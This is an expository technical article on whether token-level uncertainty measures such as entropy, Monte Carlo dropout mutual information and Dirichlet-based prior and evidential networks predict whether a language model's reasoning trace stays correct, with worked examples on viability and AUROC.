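# Does Uncertainty at a Single Token Predict Whether a Language Model's Reasoning Stays Correct?

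## What does it mean for a score at one token to predict correct reasoning?

A large language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities form the next-token distribution. A sampling procedure draws one token from this distribution and appends it to the text, and the model then runs again on the longer text.

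Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, write the probability of a whole text as a product with one factor per token:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_K)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}p(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}).$$

Each factor depends on all the earlier tokens and none of the later ones. Ordinary generation doesn't delete tokens, so a wrong digit stays in the input for everything that follows. The model can still correct it in later text ("Wait, that should be 36").

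This matters a good deal for models that reason at length, which write a reasoning trace between the question and the final answer. A trace can run to thousands of tokens and often returns to earlier steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped the structure of 1,260 traces from five models. Traces from the reasoning models averaged 19.1 checks of a step midway and 6.1 checks of an answer the model had already reached.

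A language model already computes a probability distribution over the next token in order to generate text, so anyone who can see that distribution can calculate an uncertainty score at every position. We call this a local score. The most familiar is entropy, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Other local scores measure how much several randomly perturbed runs of the model disagree, or are meant to measure how much evidence supports a prediction.

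Developers already base decisions on these scores. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues list work that uses entropy to stop a trace early, to find decision points worth exploring, and to detect unreliable answers. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists other methods that pick the most confident of several responses, weight votes between them, reward confidence during training, or restrict training updates to high-entropy tokens. These methods all rely on the score carrying information about correctness. Its definition doesn't guarantee that, because entropy is computed only from the model's own probabilities, without the answer key that determines correctness.

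A method's success or failure also doesn't establish what its score predicts. Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which four of five responses to a question share the same wrong answer. Suppose the right response has a certainty of 2 and each wrong one has a certainty of 1. The score ranks the right response above all the wrong ones, but a certainty-weighted vote still picks the wrong answer, 4 to 2. To learn what a score predicts, researchers have to compare it directly with the outcome it is supposed to predict.

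### Viability and how to estimate it

Let $h$ be a prefix, meaning the question together with the part of the trace written so far. Its viability is

$$V(h)=P(\text{final answer correct}\mid \text{prefix } h,\ \text{continued sampling}).$$

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, call the same quantity the prefix success probability, and *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a more general version called the continuation value. Computing it exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so researchers estimate it. They cut the trace at $h$, sample $N$ new continuations from the model, and use $K/N$ as the estimate, where $K$ is the number of continuations that reach the right answer.

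Li and colleagues treat $K$ as a binomial count, like the number of heads in $N$ tosses of a biased coin. The standard error of the estimate is then $\sqrt{V(1-V)/N}$. For a prefix with a true viability of 0.5, the standard error is 0.20 with 6 continuations and 0.05 with 100.

Six samples give only a rough estimate of a prefix's viability. A prefix with viability 0.5 gives two or fewer successes out of six about 34% of the time, and five or more about 11% of the time, so it can easily be mistaken for a bad prefix or a good one. Even a prefix with viability 0.39 fails all six times about 5% of the time. For a hundred failures in a row to be that likely, viability would have to be about 0.03.

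The compute needed to generate continuations keeps $N$ low. If each continuation runs to 5,000 tokens, measuring one position in one trace with a hundred continuations takes half a million tokens. In *When Are Teacher Tokens Reliable?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used six continuations for each next token they tested in an experiment comparing local scores with viability. In *PS-PPO*, Hwang and Kim (2026) used 32 per prefix.

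Some of the middling estimates are real, though. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) took 148 cases in which one to three of four attempts had succeeded, and ran four more attempts on each. Over all eight attempts, 55 cases had at most two successes, 38 had at least six, and 55 had three to five. Picking cases by their first four attempts biases these pooled rates somewhat, but in the four new attempts alone, 58% of the cases again had one to three successes, which suggests that many prefixes do leave the outcome open.

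Viability depends on both the prefix and how it is continued, including the model, the sampling settings and the length limit. *SCAN* (2025) notes that the estimate measures the potential of whichever model writes the continuations. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, Bulut found that some traces seemed to contain a breakthrough, a point after which continuations suddenly began to succeed. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096 tokens, the model solved the same problems from the first 16 tokens of the trace, so the apparent breakthrough was the point where the remaining work began to fit within the shorter limit.

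With the settings fixed, viability changes as the trace grows. Hwang and Kim tracked it through solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, and found that it often levelled off well before the end. An early warning is therefore possible in principle, but this finding doesn't show whether a local score provides one.

### Four things a score might predict

"Predicts correct reasoning" can mean at least four things:

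- **Token ambiguity:** does the model give substantial probability to more than one next token here?
- **Step error:** is the step it has just written wrong?
- **Trace correctness:** does this particular trace, once finished, give the right answer?
- **Viability:** how often would continuations from here give the right answer?

A grade-school problem shows how they differ. A box holds 12 eggs. A baker buys 3 boxes and uses 7 eggs. How many eggs are left? The answer is 36 − 7 = 29. The table gives four imaginary traces for this problem. The viabilities are invented but plausible, and each applies to the point just after the text in the first column.

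| Text so far | What follows | Token ambiguous? | Step wrong? | Finished trace right? | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The baker has" | a normal solution | yes ("has" or "buys") | no | yes, 29 | 0.98 |
| "3 × 12 = 34" | "34 − 7 = 27" | no | yes | no, 27 | 0.70 |
| "3 × 12 = 34" | "Wait, that is 36" | no | yes | yes, 29 | 0.70 |
| "Count them singly: 1, 2, 3" | a slip at 20 | no | no | no, 28 | 0.40 |

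Entropy is high in the opening words, where two verbs are both likely, but the choice between them doesn't affect whether the reasoning is correct. At "34" the model is confident but wrong. The two traces that contain "34" have the same prefix and therefore the same viability, but the model catches the mistake in only one of them. The trace that counts eggs singly contains no error at the point where we measure it, but it has started on a method that this model often gets wrong.

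Real traces can also reach a correct answer through faulty steps. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics mark the earliest error in solutions by twelve open models. Errors included miscalculations, invalid deductions, misused concepts and missing justifications. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained an error on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. A correct answer to a hard problem is therefore weak evidence that every step was correct.

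Introducing an error on purpose shows the effect of a wrong step more directly. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes an experiment that corrupts one step of a successful trace, cuts off the rest, and makes the model continue from there. Sometimes the error leads to a wrong answer, sometimes the model corrects it, and sometimes the model reaches the right answer without mentioning it.

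Models differ widely in how often they visibly correct an error and how often they reach the right answer without doing so. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, planted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 in the reasoning. Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, visibly corrected itself in 42.7% of cases on grade-school problems and 81.9% on harder problems from the MATH set. Models from the DeepSeek-R1 family visibly corrected themselves in fewer than 6% of the grade-school cases, but in 55% to 78% of them they left the error uncorrected in the trace and still gave the right final answer.

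Models may recover more easily from planted errors than from their own. When Phan and colleagues left the traces unaltered, a correct answer followed a wrong conclusion in under 2% of cases. That figure covers only errors that last to the end of the trace, so it is compatible with the frequent corrections partway through that Lee and colleagues describe.

The difference between step error and viability has caused problems in practice. A process reward model is a second model that grades reasoning step by step. Developers often train one by sampling continuations from each step and labelling the step correct if they succeed. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a grader this way on 860,000 examples, and it scored 40.1 out of 100 on finding the first wrong step. The score was 46.5 when a language model labelled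 the same examples by judging each step directly, and 56.5 with about 264,000 human-labelled examples. Continuations can succeed after a wrong step and fail after a right one, so the first grader had been trained to predict viability, which is somewhat different from correctness.

Different uses of local scores also need different targets. A developer deciding whether to abandon a trace needs a score that predicts viability, while a score that predicts trace correctness is enough to flag a doubtful answer. For branching, token ambiguity shows where the model has alternatives, but trying them helps only if some are more viable than others. A training method that gives less weight to high-entropy tokens, on the theory that the model's predictions there are unreliable, will also give less weight to harmless choices like "has" or "buys".

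### Measuring prediction with AUROC

Most of the experiments on this subject report a number called AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It has a simple meaning. Pick one positive case and one negative case at random. AUROC is the probability that the score ranks the positive one higher, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(S^+>S^-)+\tfrac12 P(S^+=S^-).$$

Suppose we use entropy to detect bad positions, where continuations usually fail, and test it on five positions. The two bad ones have entropies of 0.9 and 0.2, and the three good ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes six pairs of one bad and one good position. The bad position at 0.9 has higher entropy than all three good ones, and the bad position at 0.2 has higher entropy than only the one at 0.1. AUROC is the fraction of pairs in which the bad position has the higher entropy, so here it is 4/6,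 or 0.67. Random scores would average 0.5, and a perfect score would reach 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the good position has the higher entropy in most pairs.

AUROC depends only on the order of the entropies, so doubling every entropy would leave it at 0.67. It doesn't provide a threshold for acting on the score. It also doesn't depend on how common bad positions are, so a score with a respectable AUROC can still produce many false alarms when bad positions are rare.

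### Hard problems and bad positions

AUROC depends heavily on which pairs of responses are compared. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with two questions and ten responses to each. On the easy question, nine responses are right and all ten have a certainty of 1. On the hard question, one response is right and all ten have a certainty of 0. AUROC is 0.9 across all twenty responses but 0.5 within either question, because every response to the same question has the same score. The score therefore separates the easy question from the hard one but can't help choose between two answers to the same question.

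Bulut writes this as a weighted average:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}}=\lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}}+(1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of positive–negative pairs that come from the same problem. In the two-question example $\lambda$ is 0.18. In real data it is usually far smaller. Across the five models and three benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues tested, about 99% of the pairs joined responses to different questions, so a pooled figure said almost nothing about comparisons within a question. An experiment with only one trace per problem has no same-problem pairs of traces at all.

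Problem difficulty alone can produce a high AUROC. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by how often the other attempts at the same problem had succeeded. This score uses nothing from the trace being rated, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published type of predictor, a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations a few tokens into the trace. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled over problems but 0.496, which is chance, within problems. Another version, trained to work within problems, averaged no higher than 0.556. These classifiers are not local scores in the sense used here, but a local score can also appear predictive in pooled results because it tracks problem difficulty.

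Entropy can also track how hard a question is better than it tracks whether a particular response is correct. Zhou and colleagues averaged negative entropy over whole responses and used it to rank pairs of questions by the model's accuracy, with a success rate of 0.664. The same score had an AUROC of 0.532 for telling right from wrong responses to the same question.

Scores at single positions can mislead because a hard problem may have high entropy and low viability nearly everywhere. Entropy would then distinguish the hard problem's positions from those in other problems without locating where a trace went wrong. Liu and colleagues guard against this by subtracting each problem's average score from the scores at its positions before computing AUROC, so a position counts as uncertain only relative to others in the same problem.

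## What do predictive entropy and dropout mutual information measure?

For probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ over $K$ possible next tokens, entropy is

$$H(p)=-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k.$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is 0 when one token has all the probability, and it has a maximum of $\ln K$ when all $K$ tokens are equally likely. For example, the entropy is 0.693 nats for two equally likely tokens and 11.5 nats for 100,000.

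Very different distributions can have the same entropy. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 0.693, and a distribution that puts 0.9 on one token and spreads the other 0.1 evenly over 40 more has almost exactly the same entropy. A rule that acts on high entropy would treat these two cases alike, even though only the second strongly favours one token.

A model may also assign probabilities that its training data doesn't support. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) sketch a classifier that gives a class probability 1 for an input far from all its training data. The entropy is 0 there, even though nothing in the data supports the prediction. They propose comparing the predictions of many plausible versions of the model.

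### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to stop networks from overfitting. During training, it sets a random selection of the network's units to zero for each example. Developers normally switch it off once training ends, but Gal and Ghahramani leave it on, in a method known as Monte Carlo dropout, or MC dropout. It works as follows:

1. Draw a random mask that decides which units to keep and which to set to zero.
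2. Run the input through the masked network and record the softmax probabilities, $p_t$.
3. Repeat with fresh masks until there are $T$ sets of probabilities.
4. Average them to get $\bar p=\frac1T\sum_t p_t$.

Predictive entropy is the entropy of this average, $H(\bar p)$. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found ten gave a reasonable estimate.

The method has a Bayesian interpretation. Bayesian inference keeps a whole distribution over the network's weights $\omega$, called the posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training data $D$ and the prior assumptions. A prediction is then an average over that distribution:

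$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\omega)\,p(\omega\mid D)\,d\omega.$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ and adjusts $q$ to match the posterior as closely as possible. Gal and Ghahramani chose a $q$ that randomly sets columns of each layer's weight matrix to zero. Drawing weights from this $q$ is the same as applying dropout, as *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (2015) also points out.

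They then showed that training with ordinary dropout and a standard penalty on large weights approximately minimises the gap between $q$ and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a probabilistic model of functions. On this reading, training a network with dropout also fits an approximate posterior, and each pass draws one sample from it.

One demonstration used a small classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and tested it on twelve images of the same 1 at different rotations. The network labelled the first five images 1, the next two 5 and the last five 7. Its outputs for the two images it labelled 5 varied widely over 100 passes, which is a good reason to distrust that label.

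### What Kendall and Gal did

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, such as a blurred object boundary. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge and "can be explained away given enough data".

They worked on estimating depth at each pixel of an image and on semantic segmentation, which means labelling each pixel as road, car, wall and so on.

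For depth, the network outputs an estimate $\hat y$ and a noise variance $\hat\sigma^2$ at each pixel. The training data contain no labels for the noise, so the network learns it through the loss:

$$\frac{(y-\hat y)^2}{2\hat\sigma^2}+\frac12\ln\hat\sigma^2.$$

A large $\hat\sigma^2$ reduces the penalty for an error but increases the second term. It therefore pays the network to predict high noise only where its errors tend to be large. With $T$ dropout passes, the total variance is

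$$\operatorname{Var}(y)\approx\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\hat y_t^2-\Big(\frac1T\sum_t\hat y_t\Big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}+\underbrace{\frac1T\sum_t\hat\sigma_t^2}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

Suppose three passes estimate a depth as 4, 5 and 6 metres, each with a noise variance of 0.5. The estimates have a variance of 0.67, so the total variance is 1.17.

A classifier outputs probabilities instead of a number with a variance, so Kendall and Gal put the noise on the logits. The network predicts a mean and a variance for each logit. Their method then draws many samples of the logits from Gaussians with those means and variances, applies the softmax to each sample, and averages the resulting probabilities. This adds little computation because the network runs only once.

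Predictive entropy, which can be used to estimate epistemic uncertainty in classification, is the entropy of the softmax outputs averaged over dropout passes. It doesn't isolate disagreement between passes, because it is also high when every pass assigns the classes equal probability.

Modelling both kinds of uncertainty improved accuracy slightly. The segmentation score rose from 67.1 to 67.5 out of 100 on CamVid, a dataset of road scenes, and from 36.5 to 37.3 on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. Most of the gain came from modelling aleatoric uncertainty.

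Their experiment with different amounts of training data is more relevant here. They trained models on all or part of a dataset, then tested them on similar images and on images of a different kind. Make3D, in the table, is a set of images with depths measured by laser.

| Task | Trained on | Tested on | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 0.506 | 7.73 |
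| Depth | all of Make3D | Make3D | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Depth | quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| Depth | all of Make3D | NYUv2 | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Segmentation | quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Segmentation | all of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Segmentation | quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| Segmentation | all of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The depth figures are variances. For segmentation, the aleatoric figure is an entropy and the epistemic figure is the variance of the logits, in thousandths.

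On familiar images, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, and aleatoric uncertainty showed no steady trend. Kendall and Gal concluded that unfamiliar images raise epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. Their depth results fit this conclusion, but in segmentation, aleatoric entropy rose from 0.111 to 0.264 on unfamiliar images. Segmentation is also closer to next-token prediction, since in both the model chooses from a fixed list of classes.

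Kendall and Gal also found that the two kinds of uncertainty, when modelled separately, ranked pixels in much the same order, and that both were higher at pixels where the network was more likely to be wrong. Each pixel in these tasks has both an uncertainty score and a label that shows whether the prediction there was right, but the correctness of a language model's final answer is not a label for any single token.

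### Measuring disagreement between passes

The formula that isolates disagreement comes from work on active learning, in which a learning system chooses the examples it wants labelled. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, looked for the example whose label would provide the most information about the model's parameters. This quantity is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Computing it from the distribution over parameters is hard, but mutual information is symmetric, so they could compute it from the predictions instead:

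$$I(y;\omega\mid x,D)=H\big[\mathbb E_\omega\,p(y\mid x,\omega)\big]-\mathbb E_\omega\,H\big[p(y\mid x,\omega)\big].$$

Mutual information is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. It is large when each parameter setting makes a confident prediction but the predictions disagree. Houlsby and colleagues named their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement.

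In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) called the average entropy aleatoric and the mutual information epistemic, labels that are now familiar. They also derived a matching split for variances. In their tests on three small active-learning problems, choosing examples by mutual information gave clearly better models than choosing by total entropy on two problems, and about the same on the third, where the two measures behaved alike.

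The dropout version replaces the average over the posterior with an average over passes. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, set it out and credit it to Gal's 2016 doctoral thesis:

$$\hat I=H(\bar p)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t).$$

An example with two tokens and two passes shows how this differs from predictive entropy. Suppose the next word in the baker problem is either "has" or "buys".

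| Pass 1 (has, buys) | Pass 2 (has, buys) | Predictive entropy | Average entropy of passes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, both passes give the two words equal probability. In the next row, each pass strongly prefers a different word. The averaged distribution is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so the two rows can't be distinguished from the average alone. Mutual information is calculated from the separate passes and is always zero for a single ordinary run, so it takes more compute than entropy. Kendall and Gal reported that 50 passes often made their segmentation network about 50 times slower. Measures based on the Dirichlet distribution are designed to capture similar information in one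 pass.

The bottom row also describes a confident mistake. If every pass gives nearly all its probability to "34" as the value of 3 × 12, both scores are close to zero. Smith and Gal note that mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, so it can't reveal an error that leaves entropy near zero.

Predictive entropy and mutual information can behave very differently on images. Smith and Gal made a series of images that turned one digit into another. When they used a generative model to keep every intermediate image realistic, entropy rose where the digit became ambiguous but mutual information stayed roughly flat. Mutual information peaked in the middle of the series when they instead blended the pixels, which gives images unlike any real digit.

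They also tested a cat-and-dog classifier on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool it. Against one attack, mutual information detected the altered images with an AUROC of 0.728. Predictive entropy from the same passes scored only 0.071, because the network was far more confident on the altered images than on normal ones. Against a weaker attack, mutual information reached only 0.557, so its advantage depends on the kind of error.

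### Do dropout passes sample from a posterior?

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue that MC dropout changes the Bayesian model it is supposed to approximate. On test problems with exact solutions, MC dropout's predictive distribution gave zero probability to the true model. They also dispute that dropout captures several distinct explanations of the data, arguing that the multiple peaks in its predictions come from the method's design and don't appear in the true posterior. Gal and Ghahramani's account partly supports this, since they trace the peaks to their choice of $q$, which keeps or removes each column of weights.

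*Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review, notes that dropout training matches variational inference only when the prior over the weights meets a particular condition. Variational inference can also distort the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Depeweg and colleagues found that standard variational inference gave a different split from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method they treated as the gold standard. Their networks didn't use dropout, so this is only indirect evidence about dropout.

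Smith and Gal mapped a dropout network's uncertainty over a space of generated digit images and found "holes", regions where the images were nonsense but the network was confident. They attribute the holes to dropout exploring the neighbourhood of one good set of weights and missing others that fit the data equally well. Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of the holes, but they warn that even this doesn't guarantee a faithful posterior.

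The results also depend on the dropout rate. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's thesis, explains that for a network of fixed size, a lower dropout probability gives lower predictive uncertainty. At a probability of zero, all the passes are identical and mutual information is zero, however little the model has learned. But in one of Gal and Ghahramani's experiments, networks trained with dropout probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 began with different levels of uncertainty and ended training with almost the same level. This finding doesn't extend to a language model trained without dropout, where the person running the test picks the rate afterwards.

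The best argument for MC dropout is its performance in practice. Gal and Ghahramani found that it outperformed two specialised Bayesian methods on all ten regression datasets they tested, using a measure that penalises both inaccurate predictions and badly judged uncertainty. However, *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites several papers in which other approaches outperform it. Neither result settles whether the passes are posterior samples. Dropout mutual information can still be a useful measure of how much a prediction changes when units are dropped, but then its value as a predictor has to be shown by experiments, because the Bayesian argument doesn't establish it.

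### Is mutual information the reducible part of uncertainty?

Researchers usually measure epistemic uncertainty by mutual information and define it as the uncertainty that more data would remove. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this measure and this definition can contradict each other, even with a perfect posterior.

The proof uses two coins. All the training data come from a fair coin, and the question is about a second coin that always lands the same way. A hidden bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, determines which way it lands. Flips of the fair coin provide no information about the hidden bit, so the mutual information stays at 0.693 nats however many the model sees. One flip of the second coin would bring it to zero. Knowing the bit would remove the uncertainty, so it isn't aleatoric, but more of the same training data can't reduce it.

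Young therefore proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. Young credits earlier critics with the underlying idea. Baan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the source of uncertainty is a separate matter from whether data can reduce it, and Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the choice of model.

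Young accepts that epistemic uncertainty can be defined as "reducible" if that means reducible by some kind of data, but argues that common practice still assumes a narrower meaning, reducible by more data from the same source. Active-learning systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more examples from that source, and researchers validate new measures by showing that they shrink as the dataset grows.

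The coin example is also extreme, because the training data never include the second coin. Young shows that if even a small fraction of the data came from that coin, the uncertainty would eventually fall towards zero, although a smaller fraction would require more examples.

In Kendall and Gal's table, more training data sometimes reduces epistemic variance on indoor scenes and sometimes doesn't. Training on four times as many Make3D images cut it from 15.0 to 4.87. For segmentation, it rose from 10.9 to 11.8 after training on four times as many road scenes. Kendall and Gal noted that more training data might not remove uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, so Young's proof counts more against their short definition than against their full account.

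Young's other main result is that mutual information estimated from an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks, can fall almost to zero during training even when the true value is much larger. In a noisy version of the coin problem, the hidden bit decides whether the second coin lands heads with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The true mutual information is 0.368 nats, the same as in the second row of the two-token table. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem. The estimate from the networks' disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 by the end.

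The estimate collapsed because the networks learned the task well. The best prediction without knowledge of the hidden bit is (0.5, 0.5), and every network converged on it. Their predictions therefore resembled the first row of the table, although faithful posterior samples would have resembled the second.

Disagreement can also be too high. For linear models with more parameters than training examples, Young shows that doubling the size of the random starting weights quadruples the ensemble's variance.

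Young's proofs cover separately trained networks, so they don't apply directly to dropout passes, which all share one set of trained weights. But a language model's training also rewards spreading probability across continuations when similar text continues in different ways. If the model has learned to do this and dropout changes its prediction only slightly, the passes will all give nearly the same even split. Their mutual information will then be low even where the model lacks knowledge that would settle the choice.

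## What do prior networks and evidential networks measure?

Prior networks and evidential networks need only one run of the network for each prediction, whereas measuring disagreement with MC dropout takes many. They output a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and the spread of that distribution takes the place of disagreement between runs. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) introduced prior networks, and *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir, 2018) introduced evidential networks. Both papers deal with image classification.

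### The Dirichlet distribution

Both kinds of network use the Dirichlet distribution. Each draw from a Dirichlet is a list of probabilities that add up to 1. If the next word is either "has" or "buys", one draw might be (0.7, 0.3) and another (0.4, 0.6). A Dirichlet over $K$ classes has $K$ positive parameters, and its density at the probabilities $\mu$ is

$$p(\mu)=\frac{\Gamma(S)}{\prod_{c}\Gamma(\alpha_c)}\prod_{c=1}^{K}\mu_c^{\alpha_c-1},\qquad S=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\alpha_c .$$

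The sum $S$ is the precision. The average probability of class $c$ over all draws is $\alpha_c/S$, and this is the network's ordinary prediction. Raising the precision while keeping the average fixed brings the draws closer to that average.

Dir(50, 50) and Dir(1, 1) both have an average of (0.5, 0.5). Under Dir(50, 50), about 95% of draws give "has" a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Under Dir(1, 1), all splits are equally likely, including (0.99, 0.01). Dir(50, 50) therefore represents knowing that the two words are about equally common here, while Dir(1, 1) represents having no idea how common either is.

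Predictive entropy depends only on the average, so it is 0.693 nats in both cases. Mutual information tells them apart. It has the same definition as for MC dropout, except that the averages run over draws from the Dirichlet instead of dropout passes. Malinin and Gales give a closed form that needs no sampling:

$$I=-\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_c}{S}\Big(\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{S}-\psi(\alpha_c+1)+\psi(S+1)\Big).$$

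Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. For Dir(1, 1), the average entropy of a draw is exactly 0.5, so mutual information is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193. For Dir(50, 50), the average entropy is 0.688, so mutual information is 0.005.

They also use differential entropy, which measures how widely the Dirichlet itself is spread:

$$h=\sum_{c}\ln\Gamma(\alpha_c)-\ln\Gamma(S)-\sum_{c}(\alpha_c-1)\big(\psi(\alpha_c)-\psi(S)\big).$$

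Differential entropy can be negative. With two classes, its maximum is 0, for the flat Dir(1, 1).

| Dirichlet | Typical draws | Precision | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(99, 1) | near (0.99, 0.01) | 100 | 0.056 | 0.004 | −3.61 |
| Dir(50, 50) | near (0.5, 0.5) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.005 | −1.58 |
| Dir(1, 1) | any split | 2 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0 |
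| Dir(0.1, 0.1) | near (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0.2 | 0.693 | 0.558 | −6.26 |

Mutual information and differential entropy can give contradictory results. Most draws from Dir(0.1, 0.1) give one word a much higher probability than the other, but which word that is varies between draws. This variation makes mutual information the highest in the table. Differential entropy is the lowest because the draws cluster in two small regions.

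As with dropout, the three scores don't detect a confident mistake. They are all low for Dir(99, 1), even if the 99 is assigned to a wrong answer.

### Ordinary training leaves the precision undetermined

Any classifier with a softmax output can be read as a Dirichlet network. Exponentiating each logit gives the parameters $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_K$ of a Dirichlet whose mean is exactly the softmax output. This match does not show that the Dirichlet's precision measures how much the network has learned about an input.

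Malinin and Gales explain why this doesn't work. Developers normally train classifiers and language models with cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. That probability doesn't change if we multiply every $\alpha_c$ by the same number. For example, the logits (2, 0) and (7, 5) both give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, so they have the same loss whichever class is correct. But their precisions are 8.4 and 1,245.

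Cross-entropy gives no reason to prefer one precision to another. The precision reached at the end of training depends partly on the starting weights and the optimiser, though it may still correlate with something useful.

In *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) prove more generally that if a loss depends only on the Dirichlet's average, many different Dirichlets minimise it equally well. They also trained 40 small networks on the same two-class data, varying only the random starting weights, and the Dirichlet parameters differed widely between runs. Adding a penalty on low uncertainty made the runs much more alike, but the resulting Dirichlet then depends on the strength of the penalty.

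This is a serious problem for methods that read evidence directly from a language model's logits, since cross-entropy training leaves their overall level free.

### How a prior network learns its precision

Malinin and Gales distinguish three sources of uncertainty. Data uncertainty is their name for aleatoric uncertainty, and model uncertainty concerns the network's weights. Distributional uncertainty arises when an input is unlike the training data. Bayesian methods usually count this as part of model uncertainty, but Malinin and Gales give it a separate term:

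$$P(y\mid x,D)=\iint \underbrace{p(y\mid\mu)}_{\text{data}}\;\underbrace{p(\mu\mid x,\omega)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\omega\mid D)}_{\text{model}}\;d\mu\,d\omega .$$

A prior network outputs the middle term as a Dirichlet distribution. Malinin and Gales use a single set of trained weights $\omega$, so their network leaves out model uncertainty.

The network should output something like Dir(99, 1) for a clear example, Dir(50, 50) for a familiar but ambiguous one, and Dir(1, 1) for something unlike its training data. Training uses two collections of images to bring this about:

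1. For each familiar image, the target is a sharp Dirichlet centred on the correct class.
2. For each unfamiliar image, the target is the flat Dirichlet, with every parameter equal to 1.
3. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the target and the network's output, a measure of how much two distributions differ.

The developer chooses the unfamiliar images and the precision of the sharp targets. Malinin and Gales set the precision to 1,000 for MNIST digits and 100 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They took the unfamiliar images for CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, a similar set with different classes.

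*Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019) showed that this first version handled ambiguity badly. Suppose the same context precedes "has" half the time and "buys" the other half, and the two targets are Dir(101, 1) and Dir(1, 101). The KL divergence in the 2018 loss heavily penalises an output that misses either target, so the best single Dirichlet spreads out to cover both. Its precision falls, even though the network has seen many examples.

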